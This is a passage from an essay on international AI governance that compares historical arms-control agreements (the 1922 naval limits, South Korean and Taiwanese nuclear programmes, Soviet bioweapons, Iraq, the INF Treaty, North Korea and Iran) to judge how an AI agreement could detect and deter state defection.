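Canada is also investing in research with Germany. TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* reports that the two countries have promised 150 million Canadian dollars and €100 million for a model from LawZero, a Montreal start-up founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. They hope the model will speed up scientific research and help people supervise AI agents. If it works, it could give them safety methods to offer in negotiations. But the investment is far too small to support a threat to race. MacAskill expects the largest single training run to cost a trillion US dollars by the end of the decade.

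Britain shows how much a middle power can depend on American companies. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, has asked for more international testing and access to the latest American models, according to Mediafax's *Șeful Băncii Angliei, avertisment cu privire la Inteligența Artificială*. The companies or the American government could refuse that access.

None of these proposals makes the supply of chips or equipment conditional on slower AI development. Germany could help demand this condition because the German company Zeiss makes the mirrors for ASML's most advanced machines. But it would need at least the Netherlands, where ASML is based, to join it, and both would have to accept a serious dispute with Washington.

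## Arms control that held states back

States have sometimes kept arms agreements for years, and some have abandoned weapons programmes they had already started. These cases are the best available evidence on whether governments notice violations in time and punish them. How much the cases prove depends on what the states gave up, because a government will keep a promise not to do something it never intended to do, even without inspectors or penalties.

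### What high compliance shows

Governments comply with most of the treaties they sign, although few treaties include serious penalties. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, warn against concluding that penalties are unnecessary. Governments choose which treaties to sign and may choose undemanding ones, so high compliance doesn't show whether penalties help.

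A treaty can be judged by its depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would otherwise have done. In one model, two countries that would otherwise charge each other tariffs of 100% agree to reduce them. The larger the agreed cut, the more each country gains by cheating, and this gain grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. A 5% cut holds if each country answers a violation with two periods of high tariffs. Even the threat of ending the agreement permanently can support a cut of only about 37%.

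Many American–Soviet agreements were shallow by this measure. The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks agreement (SALT I), reached in 1972, froze land-based missile launchers at existing levels when the United States was not building any more. SALT II would have let the number of nuclear weapons grow by 50–70%. The later START agreement cut warheads by about 40%, but the Soviet Union was changing so much that nobody can say how many warheads it would have kept without a treaty.

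Downs and colleagues were criticising what they call the managerial school, which treats most violations as problems to solve together. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On compliance*, attribute violations mainly to vague treaty wording, governments' lack of means to comply, and social or economic change. They recommend clearer rules, technical help and more openness. A government that expects others to discover its cheating has less to gain from it, even if no sanctions follow.

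Chayes and Chayes also argue that no one can measure how well states keep their agreements in general. They treat both the claim that states usually comply and the claim that states cheat whenever it benefits them as starting assumptions that no count of violations can confirm. In their view, a treaty needs only as much compliance as its purpose requires. Simmons, reviewing later research, agrees that measurement is difficult, because states do not join treaties at random and the statistical corrections for this are imperfect.

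The managerial approach suits minor breaches of an AI agreement, but both it and graduated punishment may be too slow to stop a government close to breakout. An exclusive project would also require very deep cooperation, since the United States and China would have to close programmes that both consider vital.

Well-chosen rules can make enforcement easier. For decades, an international agreement limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, and tankers discharged three to more than thirty times the limit. In 1978 regulators began requiring tankers to have separate ballast tanks instead. Ports could check for the tanks and detain a ship without them, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Almost every owner complied, although the tanks were expensive and reduced the space for cargo. Limits on AI chips have a similar advantage over limits on what people do with them, as long as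 inspectors can find the chips.

### When inspection threatens the inspected

A state could prove that it was complying with an arms control agreement by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states seldom agree to this, despite how much they would save by arming less, because inspectors learn about more than violations. A visit to a military base may also show them how to attack it, or how poorly the country has prepared for war.

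In their model, one state can arm in secret, and another can respond by attacking or building up its own forces. An agreement saves both states the cost of arming and responding, and the monitoring state can use some of the savings to reward the other for complying. For an agreement to work, monitoring must be good enough that a state would not gain by cheating, but it must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would do better by attacking.

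Suppose that a state earns 10 by complying and loses this reward if others discover that it has cheated. A secret programme costs 1 in each period, and success would be worth 50. If the programme has a 10% chance of success in each period, the temptation to cheat is 0.1 × 50 − 1 = 4. The state forfeits its reward if the programme succeeds, because everyone can then see the new weapons, or if it fails and the inspectors detect it. If they detect a failed attempt with probability τ, compliance requires, ignoring any discount for the future,

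(0.1 + 0.9τ) × 10 ≥ 4.

The inspectors therefore need at least a 33% chance of detection in each period. If the chance of success doubled to 20% and nothing else changed, they would need 88%. If inspections with more than a 50% chance of detection would reveal enough to make an attack worthwhile, the agreement would be possible only with the slower programme.

Iraq's dispute with the United States shows the conflict between the two conditions. By 1996 Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, and it had no such weapons when the United States invaded in 2003. Yet it had obstructed inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that both protected him and hid weapons work. The United States was trying to overthrow Saddam, and the CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams. American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign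 that Iraq had something to hide.

Coe and Vaynman predict that states will agree to limits without inspectors when they can watch each other well enough from outside. Otherwise, they will agree to inspections only where the inspectors would learn few other secrets. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but SALT I succeeded after satellites made it possible to count missile silos. The INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles needed inspectors, and the two sides agreed to it after restricting what the inspectors could see.

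The article's cases come from arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. They show that governments repeatedly worried about what inspectors would learn, but it is harder to show that this worry did more to prevent each agreement than domestic politics or a wish for superiority.

AI makes the conflict worse because civilian and military work can use the same chips, so inspectors checking for forbidden training might learn about a country's weapons research or the weaknesses in its cyber defences. Better training methods also raise the chance that a secret programme succeeds quickly. A complete ban is harder to monitor than a cap because a small violation changes the balance of power more when nobody else has the weapon.

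One remedy Coe and Vaynman suggest is an outside inspectorate that reports only whether a state has complied. An international AI project could provide one, but both sides would have to trust it to keep everything else secret. The inspectors in Iraq formally worked for the United Nations, but that did not reassure Saddam.

### The naval limits of 1922–1936

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building battleships at great expense. At a conference in Washington in November 1921, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, offered to scrap ships his country was already building and named the British and Japanese ships he wanted scrapped in return. In February 1922 the three countries, along with France and Italy, signed a treaty that stopped most battleship building for ten years. For every 5 tons of battleships that the United States and Britain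 could each keep, Japan could keep 3.

Japan had wanted a higher ratio, but American codebreakers had read Japanese telegrams and knew that it would accept 60%. The United States and Britain also promised not to build new fortified bases in much of the western Pacific, so a smaller fleet was enough to defend Japan. In 1930 the three largest naval powers extended the pause until the end of 1936 and limited smaller warships as well.

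The treaties had no inspectors. Shipyards built battleships in the open over several years, so spies and newspaper reports were enough to follow the work. According to Coe and Vaynman, the British Admiralty considered inspection "clearly unnecessary" to check the number of ships or the size of their guns.

Governments also discussed limits on armies and aircraft but could not agree on any. A factory making airliners could switch to bombers, so France insisted on inspections. Britain refused, partly because inspectors would have seen how low its military stores had fallen. That would have given France reason to doubt Britain's promise to help defend it against Germany. Data centres resemble the aircraft factories more than the battleships, because a rival can see a large one from space but can't tell from there what its chips are doing.

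The naval powers did cheat. Two American aircraft carriers, each limited to 33,000 tons, weighed closer to 36,000. The Japanese cruiser Atago and the Italian cruiser Gorizia each exceeded its announced size by 20%. Downs and colleagues cite the historian Robert Kaufman, who found that Japan broke the rules systematically and often secretly. The United States missed most of these violations, and domestic politics discouraged it from responding to the rest.

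Downs and colleagues think this record shows what happens when an ambitious treaty lacks enforcement. Coe and Vaynman consider the excess tonnage marginal, because spies would have noticed a much larger violation. The main limit, on the number of battleships, held. The battleship Yamato, which Downs and colleagues list as a violation, was legal because the limits had expired before Japan began building it in November 1937.

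Many Japanese naval officers resented the ratio, and Japan ended the arrangement openly, giving the required two years' notice of withdrawal in December 1934. The other powers could threaten only to build more ships themselves, and Japan left anyway. Japan did not finish the battleship Yamato until December 1941, seven years after the notice. By then the US Congress had voted to enlarge the American fleet by about 70%.

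The delay gave Japan's rivals time to respond, although they could not stop Japan from leaving. A government that still had working data centres when it left an AI agreement could start a large training run within days, which is why MIRI's draft treaty would bar members from keeping large chip clusters running.

### South Korea

South Korea relied on American troops to deter an attack from the North. In 1970 the United States announced that it would withdraw one of its two divisions, and about 20,000 soldiers left. President Park Chung Hee feared the rest would follow and began a secret nuclear weapons programme. His government negotiated with France for a plant that could extract plutonium from used reactor fuel, and with Canada for a research reactor.

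In May 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor, and American officials began to look more closely at purchases of nuclear technology. By early 1975 they had concluded that South Korea was in the first stages of developing a bomb, and they estimated that the country could have a limited nuclear force within about ten years.

The United States asked France and Canada to hold back and pressed South Korea to ratify the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it did in April 1975. Park's government still wanted the French plant, and American officials then threatened to withhold financing for a nuclear power station. In December the American ambassador asked whether South Korea was prepared to endanger its wider partnership with the United States, on which its defence depended. South Korea gave up the plant in January 1976, before the United States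 had to carry out its most serious threats.

Despite the pressure, South Korean interest in nuclear weapons revived when President Carter planned to withdraw the remaining American ground troops, a plan he suspended in 1979. In 2004 South Korea disclosed that its scientists had secretly separated a small amount of plutonium in 1982 and enriched a little uranium in 2000.

### Taiwan

Taiwan began planning a nuclear weapons programme after China tested a bomb in 1964. It bought a research reactor from Canada, which started running in 1973, and set up a laboratory that could separate plutonium. International inspectors visited the reactor, and by 1976 Washington had become suspicious because of their questions and American intelligence reports. That September, Taiwan promised not to separate plutonium.

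American officials continued to doubt this promise. In 1977 they demanded that Taiwan dismantle equipment and change its research, and warned that nuclear cooperation depended on it. Taiwan bought weapons from the United States and needed American fuel for its nuclear power stations. It accepted the demands but kept the reactor and the scientists.

The United States stopped recognising Taiwan's government in 1979, and the defence treaty between them ended a year later. Congress promised to keep supplying weapons but did not promise to fight for the island. Taiwanese scientists resumed secret nuclear work in the 1980s, and by 1987 they were building a new facility for separating plutonium.

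The CIA learned of this from Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy director of Taiwan's nuclear research institute, who had been spying for the agency. He fled to the United States in January 1988. American officials used his information to confront Taiwan's new president, Lee Teng-hui, and demanded that he close the reactor. Taiwan shut it down that year.

One senior scientist could give Washington details that years of inspections and diplomatic pressure had not. In Iraq too, outsiders discovered much of the biological weapons programme only after Saddam's son-in-law fled over a family quarrel. An AI agreement could protect and reward insiders who come forward, but nobody can count on one doing so before breakout.

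### Threats that worked before anyone carried them out

In the 1970s Congress passed laws that cut aid to countries pursuing nuclear weapons technology. The sanctions that followed had a poor record of stopping programmes. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that their main effect is to deter governments from starting programmes, which this record doesn't capture. Governments that would suffer badly from sanctions have reason not to start, so the United States mostly ends up punishing those that can withstand them.

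Suppose that twenty governments would start a programme if nobody threatened them with sanctions, and that fifteen of them depend on the United States. The threat deters twelve of those fifteen. The other three underestimate it and go ahead, as do the five governments that do not depend on the United States. Sanctions then stop two of the three and none of the five. A researcher who counted only the sanctions imposed would find that they succeeded in two cases out of eight, or 25%. But the threat and the sanctions together prevented 14 of the 20 programmes, or 70%.

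Nicholas Miller of Brown University tested this idea using data on countries around the world from 1950 to 2000. He analysed how a country's economic and security dependence on the United States related to its pursuit of nuclear weapons, assembled a data set of American non-proliferation sanctions, and studied South Korea and Taiwan in detail. He found that since the late 1970s, dependent states have been less likely to start nuclear weapons programmes, and sanctions imposed on other states have mostly failed to stop their programmes. According to Miller, nearly a dozen states began programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since.

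In his doctoral thesis, Miller (2014) finds that threats can also stop a programme already under way if the government depends on the United States and has underestimated the chance of sanctions. Taiwan is one of his cases. South Korea seems to fit too, since Park started his programme before Congress had made the threat of sanctions routine.

In the deterrence condition used earlier, dependence raises the defector's loss (L), and the laws raised the chance of punishment (s) by making sanctions more automatic. Members of an AI agreement should therefore not judge penalties only by how often they reverse a violation. But a low number of violations doesn't prove that a threat works, because governments that were never tempted also start no programmes. Miller's comparison between more and less dependent states is stronger evidence because it gives a reason to expect the difference.

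Other changes in the 1970s may explain part of the decline. In *ISSF Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), the reviewers of Miller's later book on the subject generally accept that American sanctions worked. Julia Macdonald points out that nuclear suppliers began restricting their exports in the same period, which makes the effects of sanctions and export restrictions hard to separate. Andrew Coe thinks the book neglects the Soviet Union, which cooperated with the United States to keep other countries from getting the bomb.

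Coe's point suggests that Washington and Beijing could perhaps stop third countries from building advanced AI while remaining rivals, but not that either could stop the other. The United States and the Soviet Union both kept large nuclear arsenals while they discouraged other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons.

Civilian industry can make threats more effective. A Belfer Center brief on Miller's research argues that a nuclear energy programme gives a country skills it could use to build a bomb, but also exposes it to foreign intelligence and makes sanctions more costly. The brief warns that the United States is losing this influence as its nuclear industry declines. American control over AI chips could fade in the same way if other countries found new suppliers, and export bans give them a reason to look for some.

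Threats also work better if governments expect relief when they comply. Miller (2019) recommends making that relief prompt and substantial, and sometimes lifting sanctions imposed over other disputes. Otherwise a state may conclude that it will suffer whether or not it complies, which has the same effect as a high rate of false alarms. A cautious AI agreement might need to restore chip exports to a state that had given up a forbidden project, even if the members still objected to its human rights record.

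### Whether the guarantee did the work

South Korea and Taiwan both depended on the United States, which discovered their nuclear programmes before either had a bomb and threatened them over the work. As an alternative to nuclear weapons, South Korea had a defence treaty and American troops, while Taiwan had a defence treaty until 1980 and American arms afterwards. Japan in 1922 depended less on its rivals, but it could not outbuild the United States, and the ban on new bases partly made up for its smaller fleet.

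The South Korean case partly supports the view that protection mattered more than punishment. Park began his programme when American troops left, and interest revived when Carter planned to withdraw more. But the two explanations overlap, because the strongest American threat against South Korea was to remove that protection, which the United States could threaten only because the two countries were allies.

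Taiwan allows a better test. Its scientists resumed work on nuclear weapons after the United States ended the defence treaty, as one would expect if protection had helped to restrain them. But in 1988 the United States forced Taiwan to close the reactor without restoring the treaty. Pressure was therefore enough to stop the programme, although Taiwan still relied on the United States for weapons and might hope for its help in a war.

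The timing in Miller's study also suggests that threats held states back. Many countries already had American protection in the 1950s and 1960s. If protection alone had restrained them, it should have done so then, before sanctions became credible in the late 1970s. However, *The Right Tool* (Petrovics, 2021), a study of states that sought nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2012, finds that lasting peacetime commitments work better than coercion, which can backfire.

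The two findings may be compatible. Petrovics studies states that were already seeking weapons, while the main effect Miller finds is on states that never started. If threats deter the most dependent states from starting, the states that do start will be those that threats affect least. Protection may then work better for persuading a government to stop, and threats for discouraging others from starting.

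Either method is difficult to use between the United States and China. Neither country relies on the other for its defence, so neither can threaten to withdraw protection. Any guarantee would also have to come from the rival that each government fears. The ban on Pacific bases is a closer precedent, because rivals made it easier for each other to accept fewer weapons. An equivalent for AI might be verified limits on military uses, or shared control of the most advanced systems. Like the ban on bases, these would reassure a government only while its rival kept to them.

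## Arms control that failed to stop defection

Other arms agreements failed at different points. Sometimes nobody noticed a violation until it was far advanced. In other cases governments noticed and did little, or they punished the violator without stopping it. Iran's agreement broke down when a government that had promised to reward compliance withdrew first. The five premises do not cover that danger, because they concern only what happens to states that break their promises.

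### Violations found too late

In April 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and other countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned the development and production of biological weapons. Britain's draft had included on-site inspections and a ban on research. The two superpowers removed both when they negotiated the final text, according to CISSM's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. A few months before signing, the Soviet leadership had approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme.

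Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, traces the expansion partly to Soviet biologists, who had fallen behind in genetic engineering and used its military promise to win support for their research. Much of the new work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make civilian medicines. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, counts nearly 50 institutes and factories under various kinds of civilian cover, plus five military ones.

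The programme also hid its purpose from many of its own staff. Milton Leitenberg, a historian of the programme, described the system in a 2013 presentation at the University of Maryland. The public heard that an institute did civilian work, some of which was real. Another cover story was that the work was defensive. At Vector, a virus institute with 4,200 staff, only 30 people were cleared to know about the offensive work, although many others probably guessed.

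In 1979, seven years after the treaty was signed, anthrax escaped from a military institute in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. This gave the United States strong grounds to suspect a violation. The Carter and Reagan administrations protested six or seven times, and Soviet officials replied that the accusations were harming the treaty. Firm evidence came only in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the Federation of American Scientists' summary of a book by Leitenberg and Zilinskas, describes American intelligence on the programme in the 1970s as "meager and often of dubious value".

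Even then, the United States and Britain complained only in private, because they did not want to weaken the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed, and promised to end the programme. British and American teams visited some sites, but Russian officials kept them out of the main military institutes by demanding equal access to American ones and arguing over procedure. Those institutes remain closed to outsiders.

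The prospect of inspections may have had more effect than the protests. According to Leitenberg, Soviet leaders were discussing a timetable for destroying the stockpiles by November 1986, because talks on banning chemical weapons had made foreign visits likely. But the military delayed the destruction for years, and advanced research continued throughout. A government expecting inspectors may remove whatever they would recognise without ending the programme.

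The United States may also have encouraged the violation. In the late 1960s it fed the Soviet Union false information suggesting that the Americans had a secret biological programme. Leitenberg and Zilinskas think this may have strengthened a Soviet belief that the Americans were cheating, though Leitenberg found no mention of it in the available records of the Soviet leadership. Intelligence agencies might likewise exaggerate their country's AI progress to discourage a rival, and end up persuading it to race.

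Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and accepted inspectors, but in the 1980s the IAEA mainly checked nuclear material that governments had declared. Iraq built its weapons programme out of the inspectors' sight. The IAEA later acknowledged that there had been press speculation about secret work but no hard information. Its inspectors uncovered the programme in 1991, about ten years after it became secret, and only because Iraq had lost the Gulf War and the Security Council had given them much wider powers.

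With those powers, the inspectors had mapped and dismantled the programme by the time they left in December 1998, according to an IAEA report reproduced by the Acronym Institute. In 1997 the agency introduced the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access, but states can choose whether to accept it, according to Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Additional Protocol Adopted*.

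### Whether the strike on Osirak worked

Israel had tried to stop Iraq by force in June 1981, when its aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started running. Supporters of sabotage as a deterrent to AI projects might cite the strike as a success, since Iraq still had no bomb ten years later.

*Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* argues that Israel's bombing of the Osiraq reactor did not slow Iraq's nuclear weapons program. A simple bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium, and estimates of what the reactor could have produced in a year ranged from 1 kg (the CIA) to 8 kg (Israel). To divert enough for one bomb, Iraqi staff would have had to move highly radioactive rods about 1,200 times without alerting the French technicians at the reactor. If the technicians had noticed, France could have cut off the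 fuel.

Reiter reports that after the strike, the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Its leading physicist persuaded Saddam Hussein to remain in the treaty, saying, "Better we stay inside and learn how to deceive them." Inspectors could then confirm that the reactor was in ruins while Iraq continued the programme at other sites.

Jeremy Tamsett thinks the strike caused a critical delay by forcing Iraq to switch from plutonium to enriched uranium, which proved much harder to make. Reiter replies that inspectors would have blocked the plutonium route anyway. He also points out that Iraq had not solved several bomb design problems that it would have faced with either material.

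In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer used newer Iraqi sources and found that the strike forced Iraq onto a slower technical route but also prompted it to start a secret weapons programme. A decade later, Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapon.

The Israeli institute INSS's *The Begin Doctrine* is more favourable, arguing that the strikes on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 were followed by much longer delays than the damage alone would have caused. But in Iraq, a war and seven years of intrusive inspections produced much of the delay.

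In the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, Braut-Hegghammer suggests that the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the nuclear programme is. A state with little nuclear technology may find rebuilding too expensive, but one that has mastered the technology can recover faster and may become more determined. She offers this as a hypothesis, and there are few cases to test it on. If it also holds for AI, strikes would be least effective against the United States and China, which have the knowledge to rebuild.

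### Violations that went unpunished

The Treaty of Versailles (1919) limited Germany's army to 100,000 men and banned an air force, tanks and submarines. Allied inspectors worked in Germany until January 1927 and found many violations. The Allies responded at first by keeping their troops in the area around Cologne for a year after they were due to withdraw in January 1925, because Germany had not disarmed.

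Germany moved some of the forbidden work to the Soviet Union, which had not signed the treaty. German pilots and tank crews trained there, and Zilinskas describes joint exercises with chemical weapons at a site near the Volga. A British newspaper exposed this cooperation in December 1926, but the inspectors still left the following month. A member of an AI project could similarly put a secret data centre in a non-member country, where inspectors would have no right of entry.

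In March 1935, Adolf Hitler openly announced an air force and an army of about 550,000 men, so other states no longer had to detect Germany's violations. Britain, France and Italy protested, but three months later Britain signed an agreement that let Germany build a fleet 35% as large as Britain's, far above the limit set at Versailles. German troops entered the demilitarised Rhineland in March 1936, and nobody forced them out.

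Britain and France had several reasons not to punish Germany's violations. France had damaged its finances and its relations with Britain by occupying the Ruhr, Germany's industrial heartland, in 1923 over unpaid reparations. By the 1930s many people in Britain thought the treaty unfair. Britain did not want to enforce it, so France would have had to act alone, which it did not want to do. Germany would have been easiest to stop in the 1920s, but its violations then looked too small to justify intervening. By the time they looked serious, Germany had an army that could fight back.

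Russia's violation of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty also went largely unpunished, although the treaty had begun well. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. By June 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 of them, with each side's inspectors watching the other's work. Inspections continued until 2001, when the treaty's provision for them expired.

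American officials believed that by 2008 Russia was testing a forbidden cruise missile. The treaty allowed tests from a fixed launcher on land if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. The officials said Russia exploited this exception by first testing the missile over long distances from a fixed launcher, then testing the same missile from a mobile launcher at less than 500 km. Neither kind of test looked like a violation on its own.

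The United States raised the matter privately in 2013, about five years after the tests began, and publicly in 2014. Russia denied the violation and made counter-accusations. By 2017 the missile was in service. That December, the United States restricted exports to two Russian companies, a very light penalty for breaking a major nuclear treaty. The United States withdrew from the treaty in August 2019.

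The withdrawal let the United States build such missiles too, but it also freed Russia from the limits it had broken. Another reason the United States left was that China, which had never joined, had built a large force of missiles that the treaty would have banned. China's missiles made the treaty less valuable to the United States.

### Punishment that did not stop North Korea

North Korea admitted IAEA inspectors in 1992, and their analysis of samples soon showed that it had separated plutonium on more occasions than it had declared, probably starting about three years earlier. When the agency demanded access to two suspicious sites in 1993, North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. According to an interviewer in PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, the North Korean, Iraqi and South African cases arose at almost the same time and together shaped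 the IAEA's later, stronger methods.

The United States considered bombing the reactor but feared a war that would devastate South Korea. Reiter quotes General Gary Luck's warning that if the Americans copied the Osirak strike, the North Koreans would be "coming south". In October 1994 the two governments instead signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea froze its plutonium facilities under inspection in return for the promise of 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year and two reactors less suited to making bombs.

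The freeze held for eight years. But the reactors were due in 2003, and builders poured the first concrete only in August 2002. Fuel deliveries often ran late, and the United States was slow to lift sanctions. North Korea was also secretly acquiring equipment to enrich uranium, which the inspectors at its frozen plutonium sites could not see. The agreement collapsed after American officials confronted North Korea about this in October 2002. Fuel deliveries stopped, and North Korea expelled the inspectors and left the treaty in January 2003. It tested its first bomb, made with plutonium, in October 2006.

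The Belfer Center brief treats the years of the Agreed Framework as evidence that engagement contains states like North Korea better than isolation does. North Korea's secret enrichment counts against this view, and critics were right that it was cheating. But its first bomb used material that the agreement had kept frozen, and the agreement's collapse left the United States worse off.

The Security Council imposed sanctions within a week of the test and tightened them repeatedly. By the end of 2017, the sanctions banned most of North Korea's main exports, including coal and textiles, and capped its imports of refined oil. By then, North Korea had tested six bombs.

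Sanctions hurt North Korea most after it already had the bomb. The government also regarded the bomb as protection against an invasion that would end its rule, so no ordinary loss of trade could outweigh it. North Korea depended on China for most of its trade. China voted for the sanctions but did not want its neighbour to collapse, so it enforced them unevenly. In 2024 Russia, which was buying North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the sanctions.

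In the terms used earlier, L was large for North Korea's people, but G was larger for its leaders. Members of an AI project would face the same problem with a government that thought advanced AI would keep it in power.

### Iran and the American withdrawal

Iran had already broken its obligations before the 2015 nuclear agreement. In 2011 the IAEA reported that Iran had done research from the late 1990s until 2003 on how to build a nuclear weapon. The agency cited material from ten governments and a foreign scientist, according to Global Issues' *IRAN* (2011). The Security Council had demanded since 2006 that Iran stop enriching uranium. Iran did not comply with most of the Council's demands, as Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019) records, while sanctions steadily reduced its oil income.

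In July 2015, Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France and Germany. The plan's designers measured success by breakout time, defined narrowly as the time Iran would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, and wanted to lengthen it from two or three months to at least a year. Iran cut the number of centrifuges enriching uranium to about 5,000, limited enrichment to 3.67% and kept no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium. In return, it got sanctions relief starting in January 2016.

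The inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits, but in May 2018 President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement and restored American sanctions. He objected that the limits would expire and that the agreement did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups. Iran therefore faced the penalty for a violation it had not committed.

Iran stayed within the limits for another year while European governments tried, mostly without success, to keep trade going. From mid-2019 it exceeded the limits in announced steps, apparently hoping to win back the lost sanctions relief. In April 2021 it began enriching uranium to 60%, close to the 90% needed for a bomb. By June 2025 it had about 440 kg of it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. The IAEA considers about 42 kg enough for one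 bomb if enriched further, so Iran had enough for about ten. Its breakout time had fallen from a year to perhaps a week or two.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States joined later that month. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be working (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). They also ended the almost daily inspections at those sites. Israel and the United States attacked again in February 2026. The heaviest fighting ended in April, but the war was still unresolved in November.

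The inspectors know far less now than before the strikes. In November 2026 they could not establish the location or condition of 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium or of almost 8,600 kg of less enriched material, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. In the previous quarter they had inspected only the undamaged power station at Bushehr. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, that Iran declared in 2025 but has never let inspectors see.

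The IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council in September 2026, for the first time in 20 years. Iran replied that it did not have to accept full monitoring while under threat of attack. It also accused the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes. Strikes have twice followed the agency's findings. Whether or not the accusation is fair, a government that expects an adverse report to lead to military strikes has a strong reason to keep inspectors out. Coe and Vaynman found the same conflict between monitoring and security in Iraq.

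Even the search for informants has made inspection harder. The American government offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, and Iran said the offer could tempt inspectors to spy. Insiders exposed the programmes in Taiwan and the Soviet Union, so an AI agreement would need them too, but paying for secrets could make its inspectors seem less neutral.

It is too early to say whether the strikes stopped Iran from getting a bomb. They made a bomb harder to build but may have strengthened Iran's wish to have one. Nobody outside the country can check how much usable material survived.

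### Making a reward reliable

In the earlier example, sole possession was worth 10 and a share in the project 6, so d × s had to exceed 0.4 if a failed defector ended up with nothing. This assumed that a loyal member would certainly receive its share. If the government sees only an even chance of that and expects to get nothing otherwise, compliance is worth 3 and d × s must exceed 0.7. Inspection and punishment therefore have to be more effective when a state has less trust in the promised reward.

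The Iran agreement protected its two sides unequally. If Iran broke it, any one of several parties could bring back UN sanctions without facing a veto, and the Europeans did so in September 2025. If the United States broke it, Iran's only remedy was to break it as well, which made Iran look guilty. An AI agreement could reduce this imbalance by letting a state that did not receive its benefits suspend some of its duties in ways agreed in advance. The suspensions would have to leave inspectors in place.

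In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller says he thinks rewards work best when the benefits continue for as long as the recipient behaves well, and when the agreement gives nobody much reason to back out. The giver cannot later cut off a benefit it has handed over all at once, but the recipient then has no reason to stay in the agreement. Continuing benefits give the recipient a reason to stay, but leave it dependent on the giver's politics.

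A joint project could limit that dependence by taking the decision away from any single government. Under MacAskill's plan, an independent trustee could hold the equity promised to countries in good standing, and the project could require several members' consent before it cut anyone off. These safeguards would not bind the United States while it controlled most of the project's hardware and could leave with it. A formal treaty would not guarantee that it stayed, either. President Trump abandoned the Iran agreement, which was only a political commitment, but he also ended the INF Treaty, which the Senate had approved.

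### Nine cases compared

The table compares these six failures with the three cases that held. Time to detection runs from the start of the violation until other governments had strong evidence of it. The ratings are rough judgements, and experts on these cases could reasonably disagree with several.

| Case | Time to detection | Dependence on the punisher | Severity of the response | Value of the prize |
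|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval limits, 1922–36 (held until Japan left) | Short for extra ships, long for excess tonnage | Low | Low | Medium |
| South Korea, 1970s (held) | About 4 years | High | High, but mostly threatened | High |
| Taiwan, 1970s and 1980s (held) | About 3 years after its reactor started; later, during construction | High | High, but mostly threatened | High |
| Soviet biological weapons | 7 years to strong suspicion, 17 to proof | Low | Low | Unclear |
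| Iraq before 1991 | About 10 years | Low | Very high, after a war over Kuwait | High |
| German rearmament | Months to a few years | High in the early 1920s, low by 1935 | Low | Very high |
| Russia and the INF Treaty | About 5 years | Low | Low, then withdrawal | Medium |
| North Korea | About 3 years for plutonium, several for uranium | Low on the United States, high on China | High | Very high |
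| Iran after 2018 | None, because Iran announced its steps | Low | Very high, with sanctions before any breach | High |

How much a state depended on those punishing it fits the outcomes better than how quickly it was detected. South Korea and Taiwan relied on the United States for their defence and gave in to threats. No state in the table that was largely independent of the states punishing it gave up something it valued highly because of penalties short of war. The United States took about four years to recognise South Korea's programme and still stopped it, while Iran announced each of its steps and was not stopped.

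Some of the worst failures occurred in the cases with the harshest penalties. Harsh penalties mostly fall on the states that are hardest to influence, as Miller found with sanctions, so this pattern doesn't show that they backfire.

Nine cases are far too few to separate the effect of dependence from their other differences. They are also famous cases, which historians have studied because something dramatic happened, so treaties that nobody was tempted to break are probably underrepresented. The table also cannot include violations that nobody discovered, so the true average time to detection is probably longer than the average in these cases.

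### What carries over to AI

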